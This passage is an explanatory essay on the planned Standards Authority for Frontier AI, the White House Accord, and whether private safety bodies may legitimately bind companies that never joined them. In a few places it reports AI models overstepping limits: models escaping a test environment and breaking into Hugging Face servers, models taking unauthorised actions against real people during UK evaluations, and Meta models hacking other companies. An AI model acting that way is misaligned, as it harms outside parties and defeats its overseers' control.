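# When AI safety bodies set rules for companies that are not their members

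## What does it mean for an AI safety body to bind a company that never joined?

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) is a planned private body that would set safety standards for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are organising it. OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026 that the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight.

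Other companies also build frontier models, and many more build smaller models or sell products that run on someone else's. None of them has agreed to SAFA's rules, but the rules could still govern them. People disagree about whether a private body should govern non-members without a law authorizing it.

The fullest public account of SAFA's planned work is 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language summary of The Information's reporting. SAFA would support third-party tests of new models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and set up a system for qualifying independent auditors. It would also spell out what the developers' earlier voluntary promises require in practice, which is a substantial task because a promise to test a model thoroughly can mean an afternoon's work or three months' work.

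It is much less clear who would have to meet these standards. As of September, the organisers had not settled how membership would work or how widely the standards would apply. Meta and many developers of open-source models will probably fall outside the first round of evaluations. According to 李, however, a model whose capabilities passed a certain threshold could still come under SAFA's standards, and SAFA itself would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluating. SAFA would therefore decide how far its own standards reach, and they could cover a company that never applied to join.

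Even less has been settled about enforcement. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the organisers have not set out any powers. A company that failed a SAFA test might therefore face a fine, bad publicity or nothing. The working group also had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already tests some frontier models. Some members of the group doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up, but nobody has worked out how SAFA and CAISI would divide the testing.

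The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. In 李's account, the draft stalled after Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Nvidia's, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before it went any further. So the companies seem to have accepted the lack of government oversight as a fallback rather than chosen it on principle. Their search for a leader supports this reading. They have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, who was a White House adviser on AI until June 2026, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Others under discussion include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state.

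Nothing more about SAFA's charter, members or powers seems to have become public by early December 2026. Objections had begun by September, when Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez did not dispute that AI needs guardrails, but questioned "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect, as quoted in The Straits Times.

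### What a self-regulatory organization is

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, run wholly or partly by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for that industry. A trade association, by contrast, promotes its members' interests, mostly by lobbying. It may publish a code of conduct but rarely punishes anyone for breaking it. A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, writes technical specifications that anyone may adopt, and largely leaves buyers, regulators and private certifiers to check who has adopted them. An SRO inspects firms, hears complaints, and can fine, suspend or expel those that break its rules. A government agency does all of that too, but its powers come from a statute, its leaders answer to elected officials, and a company that dislikes a decision can usually challenge it in court.

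By that test, SAFA may turn out not to be an SRO. If its organisers never give it a way to punish anyone, it will be a standards body that also helps with testing.

An SRO on its own usually lacks a statutory backstop, meaning a law or public regulator that can enforce, correct or replace its rules. Suppose an SRO orders a developer to delay a new model, and the developer refuses. If the SRO has no backstop, it can expel the developer, but the developer can still release the model. A regulator could enforce the order. The backstop also protects the developer, because if the order was really meant to help its competitors, the developer can appeal to someone who doesn't work for them. If the SRO stops doing its job, the regulator can write the rules itself. A supervised SRO is one whose rules and penalties a government agency can approve, change or overturn.

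The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit corporation that writes rules for US securities brokers, inspects them, and fines or expels those that break the rules. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

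SAFA's organisers took FINRA as their model. The idea goes back to July 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US body on FINRA's pattern that would test the most powerful systems before release, with most of the money coming from industry. But the version that the three companies are now planning keeps only the private half of the pattern. FINRA reaches practically every broker because a statute makes membership compulsory, and a broker with a grievance can take it to the SEC. SAFA, on the reports so far, has no equivalent of either. (Congress could supply both, and several people have proposed that something like it should.)

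### Who counts as an outsider

A member is a firm that has accepted a body's rules, by choice or because the law requires it. An outsider is anyone the rules affect who has not joined the body or has no vote in it. A company is an outsider only in relation to a particular body. Microsoft, for instance, co-founded one of the groups below and contributes software to another, but it isn't among SAFA's organisers and did not sign the White House's accord on AI safety.

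Outsiders come in several kinds, and a rule can hit each of them differently:

- A rival that declines to join. Cohere is an obvious candidate, and so is Meta as far as SAFA goes. A company the size of Meta could easily afford to comply. What it would object to is competitors writing its rules.
- A small entrant. For a start-up the price of an audit may matter more than its content, and a start-up is unlikely to be in the room when larger companies decide what the audit covers.
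- An open-weight developer, which publishes its model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify the model. Many safety rules assume that the developer can watch how people use a model and switch off access. An open-weight developer can't do either once the files are out.
- A company that deploys models other people built. A hospital-software firm trains nothing, but if its supplier has to withdraw a model or restrict what it will do, the firm's product changes too.
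- A foreign developer. The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI release open-weight models close to the American frontier. They have no seat in an American industry group, and no vote for the American politicians who might supervise one.
- The public. People who never buy an AI product still bear the risk if a model helps someone build a weapon or breaks into a hospital's computers.

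These outsiders don't want the same things from a safety body. A rival or a start-up mostly fears rules that are too heavy, or that favour the firms that wrote them. The public has at least as much to fear from rules that are too light, because the firms writing them would also have to pay to comply, which gives them a reason to demand little. A body can fail both groups at once, for example by requiring expensive paperwork that large companies can easily afford but that doesn't make any model safer. We therefore need to know which outsiders are objecting, and to what, before we can learn much from their objections.

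### Degrees of binding

A safety body binds a company when the consequences of non-compliance are so severe that the company has no reasonable alternative to obeying. Those consequences can come from the law or from the market. Most of what AI safety bodies do today falls well short of binding companies, so this section describes their influence on a scale from advice that anyone can ignore to a legal ban.

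1. **Published advice.** A body writes down what it considers good practice and leaves everyone free to disregard it. In August 2026 an industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, published a draft scheme named SAFE (Shared AI Findings Exchange) for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) describes a confidential channel through which organisations would hand over details of attacks, misbehaviour and near misses. A developer that never reports anything would lose nothing except the lessons.

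2. **A public pledge.** Companies sign a promise, and breaking it costs them some reputation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral did this in November 2026 when they signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms, as Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported. A French safety group, CeSIA, complained that the call lacked teeth. A pledge hardly touches a company that didn't sign, unless customers or journalists start asking why it didn't.

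3. **Market pressure.** Buyers, investors or insurers begin to favour companies that meet a standard, although nobody has told them to. The example here is a framework under which US developers can hand a new model to the government for up to 30 days of review before release. It is voluntary, and the administration has kept its text private. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the framework appears to leave out open-weight models altogether. That might sound like a favour to the companies that make them. Some of these companies worry that it is the reverse, because customers may come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". So far this is a fear and not a measured loss of sales.

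4. **A gatekeeper's condition.** A gatekeeper is a firm or public body that can deny outsiders something they need, such as cloud computing, insurance or a large contract. If it makes compliance a condition, ignoring the standard means doing without. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* contains a proposal of roughly this sort. A critique from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) refers to it as a "procurement gate", which suggests that government buyers would turn away models that fall short. The critique adds that the gate, like the blueprint's audits and severe-risk evaluations, depends on prerequisites that OpenAI left unstated. A buyer can't very well reject a model for failing a test that nobody has agreed on.

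5. **A legal requirement or prohibition.** The state punishes non-compliance, whatever the company has or hasn't signed. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, including systems that score people on their social behaviour and then treat them worse in unrelated settings. The ban applies to any company that offers such a system in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, and a violation can cost up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

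Binding in the strict sense starts somewhere in the middle of this scale, and the exact point depends on the outsider's alternatives. If one bank stops buying from a developer that lacks a certificate, the developer can sell to other banks. If every large cloud provider requires the certificate, a developer without its own data centres has to get one in practice, even though no law requires it. The same condition might bind a start-up but barely affect a large company that owns its own computers.

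A rule can also become more binding even if its wording stays the same. An insurer might copy published advice into its policies, or a legislature might copy a pledge into a statute. This is why outsiders pay attention to documents that don't bind them when published.

### Where the existing bodies stand

Five bodies or agreements already do some of what SAFA's organisers have in mind. Two are industry groups, two are government institutes and one is a pledge between companies and a president. The last column of the table shows how far each one binds companies that are neither members nor signatories.

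| Body | Who wrote its rules | Who agreed to them | Whom they reach | Hold on outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | Its members | Members, and anyone who copies their practices | Published advice |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Five companies led the SAFE draft | Nobody yet: SAFE went out for comment in August 2026 | Organisations that choose to report incidents | Published advice |
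| CAISI (US) | Commerce Department staff | Developers that partner with it | Those developers, plus anyone whose model it can obtain | Published advice, with some market pressure |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | UK government staff | Developers that give it access | Those developers, plus anyone whose model it can obtain | Published advice, with some market pressure |
| White House Accord | Mark Zuckerberg, with help from Jensen Huang and officials | Six companies | The signatories, though its wording covers every frontier developer | A public pledge |

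The Frontier Model Forum is the oldest of the industry groups. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes technical guidance and gives members a place to compare safety practices. SAFA's organisers want a stronger body that can take a direct part in testing. Three of the forum's four founders now want a second organisation, which suggests that the first has limits but doesn't prove that a second will do better. In 李's account, a sceptical person who had worked with the forum suggested that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by founding an institution.

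The Open Secure AI Alliance grew much faster, and from a different part of the industry. It launched on July 27, 2026 with about two dozen members and had more than 120 a week later, including Intel, Visa, BlackRock and Capital One. Many of these firms mainly buy or deploy AI, and such firms are usually outside the groups that set the rules. Six days before the launch, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face then helped lead the SAFE draft with Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Red Hat. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies that matter most for SAFE, have not joined the alliance. SiliconANGLE reported their absence that August. The alliance has therefore written a reporting scheme for incidents that happen largely inside companies it has no authority over. SAFA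 plans its own incident rules, and the two sets of requirements could easily differ.

CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute are government bodies, but they can't give orders to developers. Both test models largely by agreement with the developers, and neither has a statutory power to stop a release. They do have expertise and access to secrets. OpenAI argues in its blueprint that no private company can replicate what the federal government brings to this work, including classified intelligence and expertise in biological, chemical and nuclear defence. This argument is awkward for OpenAI because it is also planning a private standards body, and it may help to explain why SAFA's working group has found it hard to decide who should do the testing.

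The two institutes reach some companies that never agreed to anything, because publishing a result requires nobody's consent. In 2025 CAISI published an unfavourable evaluation of models from DeepSeek, whose parameters it could download. A developer that keeps its model closed has more say over what an institute sees, but the results may still be unfavourable. The British institute reported that in July 2026 two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity evaluations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Nolan notes that the institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safety filters, which a customer who reads only the headline number may not know. Public test results can put real pressure on a company, and that pressure isn't always proportionate to what the test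 found.

#### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The company leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

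Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarised its four commitments. A company that trains and deploys frontier models should:

- run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats;
- give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems they find;
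- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the same controls;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company acts on them.

As part of the first commitment, the companies promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). Three of the six signatories had recently disclosed such incidents. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which overlaps a good deal with what SAFA would do.

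Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the accord to a conversation that Zuckerberg, one of its signatories, had at a state dinner the week before. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, he spoke with House Speaker Mike Johnson and then circulated a draft. Huang gathered support among the other executives and, along with administration officials, helped shape the text before the lunch at which the group agreed to it. By 李's account, opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang had stalled the federally supervised body. Within about a week, the industry had produced two competing answers to who should write its safety rules, and Meta had drafted one while remaining outside the other.

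Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Neither seems to have given a reason at the time. Microsoft's later position goes further than the accord. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published in December 2026, argues that governments should test the most advanced models before release and that this testing should be mandatory "under the rule of law". A company can evidently stay out of a voluntary scheme because it wants more regulation, not only because it wants less.

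The September text gave no dates. Those came on December 3, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has until December 31, 2026 to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, and that it should have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027. The companies only "will aim to" have the board committee meet by January 31, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

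There is no penalty for missing any of this. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", which makes it a public pledge on the scale above. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also compared it to "a constitution", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". A pledge can still constrain its signatories if they expect a law to follow when they break it. The signatories left that possibility open in a sentence quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026): "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." But *Read the deal* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that earlier the same day Trump had promised that the government would not limit the development of AI or support calls for guardrails. A company considering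 whether to cut a corner in January 2027 would therefore have little reason to fear that Congress would act by February.

For companies that didn't sign, the sentence about codification is probably the most important one in the document. The commitments describe what all companies that train and deploy frontier models should do, not just the six signatories. Zuckerberg spoke of an accord that "the whole industry could come to". If Congress turned it into law as written, Microsoft, Amazon and any later entrant would have to obey rules that a competitor drafted. That objection would be much weaker, though not quite gone, because the rules would have been passed by elected legislators whom these companies can lobby.

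The accord could also extend SAFA's rules to companies outside SAFA without action by Congress. Each signatory has promised to hire an independent auditor, but the reported terms don't settle who counts as qualified, and SAFA's organisers want it to qualify auditors. If SAFA publishes a list of approved auditors in early 2027, and the White House, investors or insurers come to treat an audit by anyone else as worthless, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX would have to meet a standard written by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX aren't helping to organise SAFA, and in signing the accord they promised only to hire an independent auditor.

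## What could make a body's authority over outsiders legitimate?

A body is legitimate if it has a right to have its rules obeyed. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes having this right from being believed to have it. Every AI company in America might follow SAFA's rules out of habit or fear, even if SAFA had no right to command them.

A body also needs more than good rules to have a right to be obeyed. Suppose SAFA tells developers to check whether new models can help someone build a biological weapon. A developer outside SAFA would have an excellent reason to do that even if SAFA didn't exist. Now suppose SAFA requires sixty days of testing by an auditor from its own list, and the developer sincerely believes that thirty days with a different auditor would be just as safe. If SAFA has legitimate authority over the developer, the developer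 still has some reason to comply, simply because SAFA made the rule. Philosophers call this a content-independent reason. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of a club, where someone who has agreed to follow the rules has a reason to follow each one, whether or not it is a good rule.

An outsider never joined the body, so its reason to follow the body's rules has to be something other than membership. The hypothetical sixty-day rule is a useful test of the main grounds of authority that philosophers have proposed.

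### Consent

John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) argues that because people are naturally free and equal, nobody can be subject to a political power without consenting to it. A person gives up some of this freedom by agreeing to obey. By this argument, SAFA would have authority over Google once Google signed its charter, but not over a developer that refused to sign.

Tacit consent can't give SAFA authority over a developer that has publicly refused to join. Locke turned to tacit consent because he knew that few people expressly agree to obey their government. He held that anyone who owns land in a country, or merely travels on its roads, accepts its laws for the time being. SAFA could similarly argue that a developer accepts the industry's standards by selling in the industry's market. But A. John Simmons explains in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979) that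 silence counts as consent only if people know that someone is asking for their agreement, have a reasonable chance to object, and can object without terrible consequences. A public refusal to join is about as clear an objection as a developer can make.

A developer might join SAFA because every large cloud provider demands it. Buchanan and Keohane discuss a similar case. A weak state would suffer serious costs by staying out of the World Trade Organization, so its membership is hardly voluntary, and consent has to be substantially voluntary to legitimate anything. Consent therefore does less to justify SAFA's authority the more pressure developers are under to join.

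But requiring strict consent also rules out much of the authority that most people accept. A drug company can't escape the Food and Drug Administration by declining to recognise it. Simmons accepts the conclusion that most citizens have no duty to obey the law just because it is the law. Anyone who rejects that conclusion needs a basis for authority other than consent, and can't dismiss SAFA merely because a developer refused consent.

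### Fair play

H. L. A. Hart proposed a ground that doesn't depend on agreement in *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), and John Rawls developed it as the duty of fair play. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A group of people run a joint venture under rules, and they limit their own freedom to make it work.
2. Somebody else benefits from their restraint.
3. To take the benefits without accepting the limits is to take advantage of the people who accept them.
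4. The participants may therefore demand similar restraint from that person.

If SAFA's members hold back risky models, a developer outside SAFA gains too, because there are fewer incidents, the public trusts AI more, and Congress is less likely to pass a harsh law in a panic. Hart's argument suggests that the members could fairly ask the developer to hold back its own risky models.

Robert Nozick replied in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with an example. Your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns spending a day broadcasting music and stories, which you have sometimes enjoyed from your window. Nozick thought you don't have to give up a day when your turn comes, because you never asked for the broadcasts, and people can't put you in their debt by pressing benefits on you.

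Rawls's version partly avoids this objection, because it covers only people who voluntarily accept the benefits of a just scheme. Our developer benefits from public trust in AI whether it wants to or not, but it can choose whether to download SAFA's threat reports, use its shared tests, and tell customers that its models meet SAFA's standards. A developer that does all this would find it hard to justify refusing to report its own incidents in return, though it still wouldn't owe SAFA sixty days of testing on every model.

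George Klosko offers a bolder reply in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992). He argues that some goods, such as national defence, are so important that we can presume everyone wants them, and that people who receive them owe a share of the cost even if they didn't ask for them. Protection against an AI-assisted epidemic seems to fit this argument much better than neighbourhood radio does. But Klosko also requires the costs to be shared fairly, and the sixty-day rule may not meet that requirement, because sixty days could be a nuisance for Google but use up most of a start-up's remaining cash.

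### Better judgement

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) justifies authority by the service it performs for the people who obey. An authority should base its orders on reasons that already apply to those people. It has authority over a person if that person would act on those reasons more successfully by following its orders than by deciding alone. The order then replaces the person's own weighing of the reasons. For example, two people who take a dispute to an arbitrator have to stop arguing once the arbitrator decides, because otherwise the decision can't settle the dispute.

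SAFA could have legitimate authority over our developer even if the developer hasn't consented to it. The developer already has a strong reason not to release a model that would help someone make a pathogen. If SAFA's testers have studied failures at a dozen companies and judge that risk better than the developer does, the developer should defer to them. SAFA could also have authority where any common rule is better than none, such as on the format of an incident report.

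On Raz's account, though, authority varies with the person and the subject. SAFA might have authority over a start-up that employs no biologists, but not over a company whose biosecurity team is better than SAFA's. This is awkward for a body that wants one rule for everybody, and it gives each developer an incentive to overrate its own team. Raz later added that obeying a better judge is appropriate only when getting the right answer matters more than deciding for oneself. Rules about biological weapons easily meet that condition, though rules about the tone of a chatbot's jokes probably don't.

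Stephen Darwall objects that better judgement doesn't give anyone a right to command. A financial adviser may know far better than I do how much I should save, and I may be foolish to ignore the advice, but I don't wrong the adviser by ignoring it. I find this objection persuasive against SAFA in particular. Its expertise gives outsiders a good reason to listen, but doesn't by itself make them answerable to SAFA when they don't.

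### Democratic authorization

People disagree about which rules are fair but have to live under common ones. They are also fallible and tend to favour proposals that suit their own interests. Thomas Christiano argues in *The Authority of Democracy* (2004) that an equal vote is how a society can publicly treat them all as equals despite this. Someone who disobeys a democratic law because they disagree with it puts their own judgement above everyone else's, so legislators may bind people who voted against them.

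If Congress gave SAFA the power to set testing periods, an American developer could no longer object that it had never agreed to them. Congress hasn't done this, and the White House's request for an industry agreement doesn't delegate power to anyone. SAFA's supporters could say that it is filling a gap until Congress acts, but legislatures sometimes leave gaps on purpose, and a private body that fills one may be overriding a choice made by elected legislators.

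A statute wouldn't settle everything either. Buchanan and Keohane note that officials in any modern state make many decisions that voters never see, and that the public's influence weakens with each further delegation until it is merely nominal. A law that only required SAFA to "promote safety" would let its board choose between thirty days and sixty. A vote in Congress also gives no say to people in other countries, who may bear much of the risk.

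### Participation, process and results

Political scientists often sort these considerations by where they arise in the making of a rule. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from participation by the people, from output legitimacy, which comes from effective results for them. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* adds throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is efficient, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation.

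A body can sometimes make up for weak participation with strong results. Most voters tolerate not setting interest rates themselves as long as the central bank does its job. A bad process is harder to offset because, as Schmidt observes, corrupt or biased practices also cast doubt on participation and results. If outsiders suspected that SAFA had chosen its auditors to suit its founders, they would have little reason to believe the auditors' reports that models were getting safer.

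Buchanan and Keohane combine several of these considerations in a standard for institutions that can't be fully democratic. They meant it for bodies that governments create, such as the World Trade Organization, so it applies to SAFA only by analogy. Under this standard, an institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states, not persist in serious injustice, provide benefits that people couldn't otherwise get, and act consistently with its stated goals and procedures. It should also give outsiders the information they need to check whether it meets these conditions and to challenge the terms of its accountability.

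That last requirement is more demanding than ordinary accountability. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its biggest donors. SAFA could likewise be fully accountable to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and to nobody else. Buchanan and Keohane also compare a secretive institution to someone selling a used car who won't let a mechanic inspect it. The buyer may reasonably assume the worst. SAFA would have good reason to keep some things secret, such as a test result that shows how to attack a power grid. It would be harder to justify secrecy about why the testing period is sixty days.

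The benefit a body must provide is judged against the alternatives. If another feasible institution would do significantly better without committing serious injustices, the existing one has a weaker claim to be obeyed. SAFA's founders can answer that they wanted federal oversight and didn't get it. That is a fair defence as long as a supervised body isn't feasible, but it would no longer hold if Congress offered one.

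Legal scholar Julia Black's *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* examines how regulators without a legal mandate win acceptance in practice, but doesn't try to settle when they deserve it. These regulators need acceptance more than government agencies do because they often have no law to fall back on, yet different groups want incompatible things from them. Regulated firms usually want industry representatives and technical experts in charge, while campaigners and governments usually want a broader board. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, tries to manage this conflict by dividing its members' votes among social, environmental and economic chambers. ICANN, which oversees internet domain names, kept changing its structure to satisfy its critics and, according to one assessment Black cites, ended up with little legitimacy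 in anyone's eyes.

Black also reports Michael Froomkin's view that ICANN is a legitimate body for technical coordination but not for broader policy, because so few people can take part in its decisions. A similar distinction might suit SAFA. Three companies could reasonably publish a common format for incident reports, but deciding which models the world may have is a broader policy decision. Narrow membership is also a more serious defect when a body applies its standards to non-members.

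### The case for binding outsiders anyway

The best argument for binding a developer that refuses to join starts from the harm its model could do to everyone else. In an example with invented numbers, five developers are each deciding whether to delay a new model for extra testing. A developer that delays while its rivals do not loses 10 in business, but its delay reduces the expected harm from its model by 30. The developer would have borne 4 of that 30 through lawsuits and lost customers, its four rivals 1 each, and the public the remaining 22.

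A developer that delays alone pays 10 to save itself 4, for a net loss of 6. If all five developers delay, none of them loses customers to a rival, and the cost of delay drops to perhaps 3. Each developer then saves 8 and pays 3, for a net gain of 5, while the public gains 110. But a developer that defects still saves 4 because the others delay, and it takes some of their customers. If those customers are worth more than 1, it does better by defecting. The agreement will tend to collapse unless somebody can bind the defector.

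In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar proposal, calling for companies and countries to coordinate a slowdown and asking the US government to "mediate or at least enable" it (Yildirim, 2026, *Zuckerberg Is Feeling Himself, Rejects Calls for Cooperation on Safety*). AI models have already harmed third parties. Fortune (2026) quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a safety non-profit, as saying that AI models, including Meta's, had hacked other companies on at least three occasions.

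The example contains two arguments for binding outsiders, and they support different kinds of body. The first is that developers want to stop defectors, which supports an agreement among developers. But this gives them no reason to count the public's 22, so they might all agree on a delay that is far too short. The second is that the public's share should count, which requires someone to represent the public. The case for binding outsiders is therefore strong, but much of it supports having a government do the binding, or at least supervise it.

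SAFA's supporters might reply that stopping a dangerous act doesn't require authority. Locke himself thought that before governments existed, anyone had the right to restrain an attacker. If a developer were about to release a model that plainly helped people make nerve gas, a cloud company could refuse to host it without claiming a right to rule. This argument covers clear emergencies, but not a developer that has tested for thirty days and honestly thinks that is enough.

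### Zuckerberg's objection

Mark Zuckerberg said in an interview, "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination" (Stern, 2026, *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview*). He thinks each lab should take whatever time it needs when it finds a problem. In a September 15 social media post, he had argued that labs have "a strong natural incentive" to align their models because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He also said labs face "significant liability" for harm (ABC News, 2026, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*). As evidence, he cited Meta's decision to hold back its Muse agent for several months over safety and security, without asking anyone else to do the same.

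Zuckerberg is claiming that the developer's own stake in safety, set at 4 in the example above, is really larger than the cost of delay, set at 10. He is probably right about some defects. An agent that books the wrong flight or leaks its owner's email will lose customers quickly, and the Muse delay is a reasonable illustration. But a customer who wants help breaking into a hospital's computers will be satisfied with an agent that provides it. Developers lose business much more reliably for harming users than for harming strangers. As Yildirim notes, Meta has admitted that one of its models hacked into another company's system during testing, and the company it harmed was a third party.

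Liability is the stronger half of the argument because it covers harm to strangers. But a company can't pay out more than it owns, so it would lose no more from the worst outcomes than from one that just bankrupts it. A start-up with few assets has even less to lose.

Zuckerberg has a stronger point about concentrated power. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that in August he argued the biggest risk from AI is a single entity with too much control. If five labs each set their own tests, they may catch different problems, but if one body sets the tests for all of them, they would all miss whatever it overlooks. This is a good reason to let developers meet a common safety target by different methods, but a weak reason to let them choose the target.

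It's also unclear how broadly Zuckerberg meant his objection. Stern was asking him about a slowdown, and less than a week after the interview appeared, he signed the accord he had drafted, in which the companies agree to meet regularly to set standards. He may object only to binding coordination. Accounts differ on whether he opposed a government-backed body. A White House official told Politico that he did, while another source said he asked only that its appointees share the president's light-touch approach, according to The Next Web.

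### Can competitors judge each other?

Locke thought people needed government partly because they are bad judges in their own cases. SAFA's founders would judge their rivals' cases, but they have a stake in those too. They could be too hard on an outsider whose model threatens their sales, and too easy on each other, since each will need the others' leniency someday. Ro Khanna (2026), who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, made a similar complaint about the White House accord: "We do not let airlines certify their own planes and grade each other."

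One argument for a body's authority over outsiders is that their competitors know the most about how frontier models fail. Another is that companies will rarely write absurdly strict rules that they must also follow. This protects outsiders only when a rule burdens everyone about equally. For example, OpenAI could easily meet a remote shut-off requirement, but no open-weight developer could.

A better reply is to let the companies supply the expertise while someone else makes the decisions. Engineers from member companies could help design a test, independent staff could run it, and a developer that failed could appeal to a panel with no stake in the result. Khanna's comparison isn't quite right, because nuclear operators in the United States do review each other's plants, though they do so alongside a federal regulator that can shut a plant down.

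Meta has the same problem on a smaller scale. Zuckerberg said in August that Meta's independent board would approve its safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases met them, Axios reported. That may well be better than leaving those decisions to the product team. But an arrangement Meta set up for itself can't reassure the public much more than one Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set up for themselves.

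### Six questions to ask of any body

No single ground of authority gives SAFA a general right to bind a developer that refuses to join, but together the grounds suggest what such a body would need. It seems sensible to treat the six questions below as cumulative rather than pass-or-fail, as Buchanan and Keohane do with their own substantive conditions, so that a body's claim to authority grows stronger as it has good answers to more of them. How many it needs depends on its power. A body that publishes advice hardly needs to justify itself, while one that can shut a developer out of the market should have good answers to nearly all six.

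1. **Who authorized it?** Members' signatures authorize a body to govern members. For outsiders the clearest authorization is a statute, preferably one that specifies which decisions the body may make.

2. **Did outsiders have a voice?** A vote is best. At a minimum, the body should publish a draft, invite objections and answer them before the rule takes effect. The public should be able to object as well as the companies, because it bears most of the risk.

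3. **Can outsiders avoid it?** If ignoring the sixty-day rule would cost a developer its cloud computing, its decision to comply says nothing about whether it accepts the rule.

4. **Does it give reasons?** An outsider should be able to find out why the period is sixty days and what evidence would change it. Where the evidence is too dangerous to publish, someone independent should be able to read it.

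5. **Can an impartial party overturn it?** That party could be a court, an agency or an arbitrator, provided the body's members can't appoint or dismiss whoever decides. It needs access to the evidence, and it has to act quickly enough that a successful appeal is still worth something to a company waiting to release a model.

6. **Does it work?** The body should reduce serious harm by more than the feasible alternatives would, and at a cost that doesn't fall mainly on the firms that had no part in writing the rules. A body that has only just opened can't show this yet, which is a reason to give it limited powers at first and to set a date for reviewing them.

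## How do private rules reach outsiders without a law behind them?

A private body can't fine a company that hasn't agreed to its rules, but it can get others to put pressure on that company to comply. A supplier may stop selling to the company, a buyer may require a certificate, an insurer may charge more or refuse coverage, and a court may treat the body's standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done. These routes differ in what the outsider loses by refusing and in whether anyone can review the decision.

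The hypothetical developer from the previous section, which tests its models for thirty days and won't accept SAFA's invented sixty-day rule, could face all four.

### A supplier refuses service

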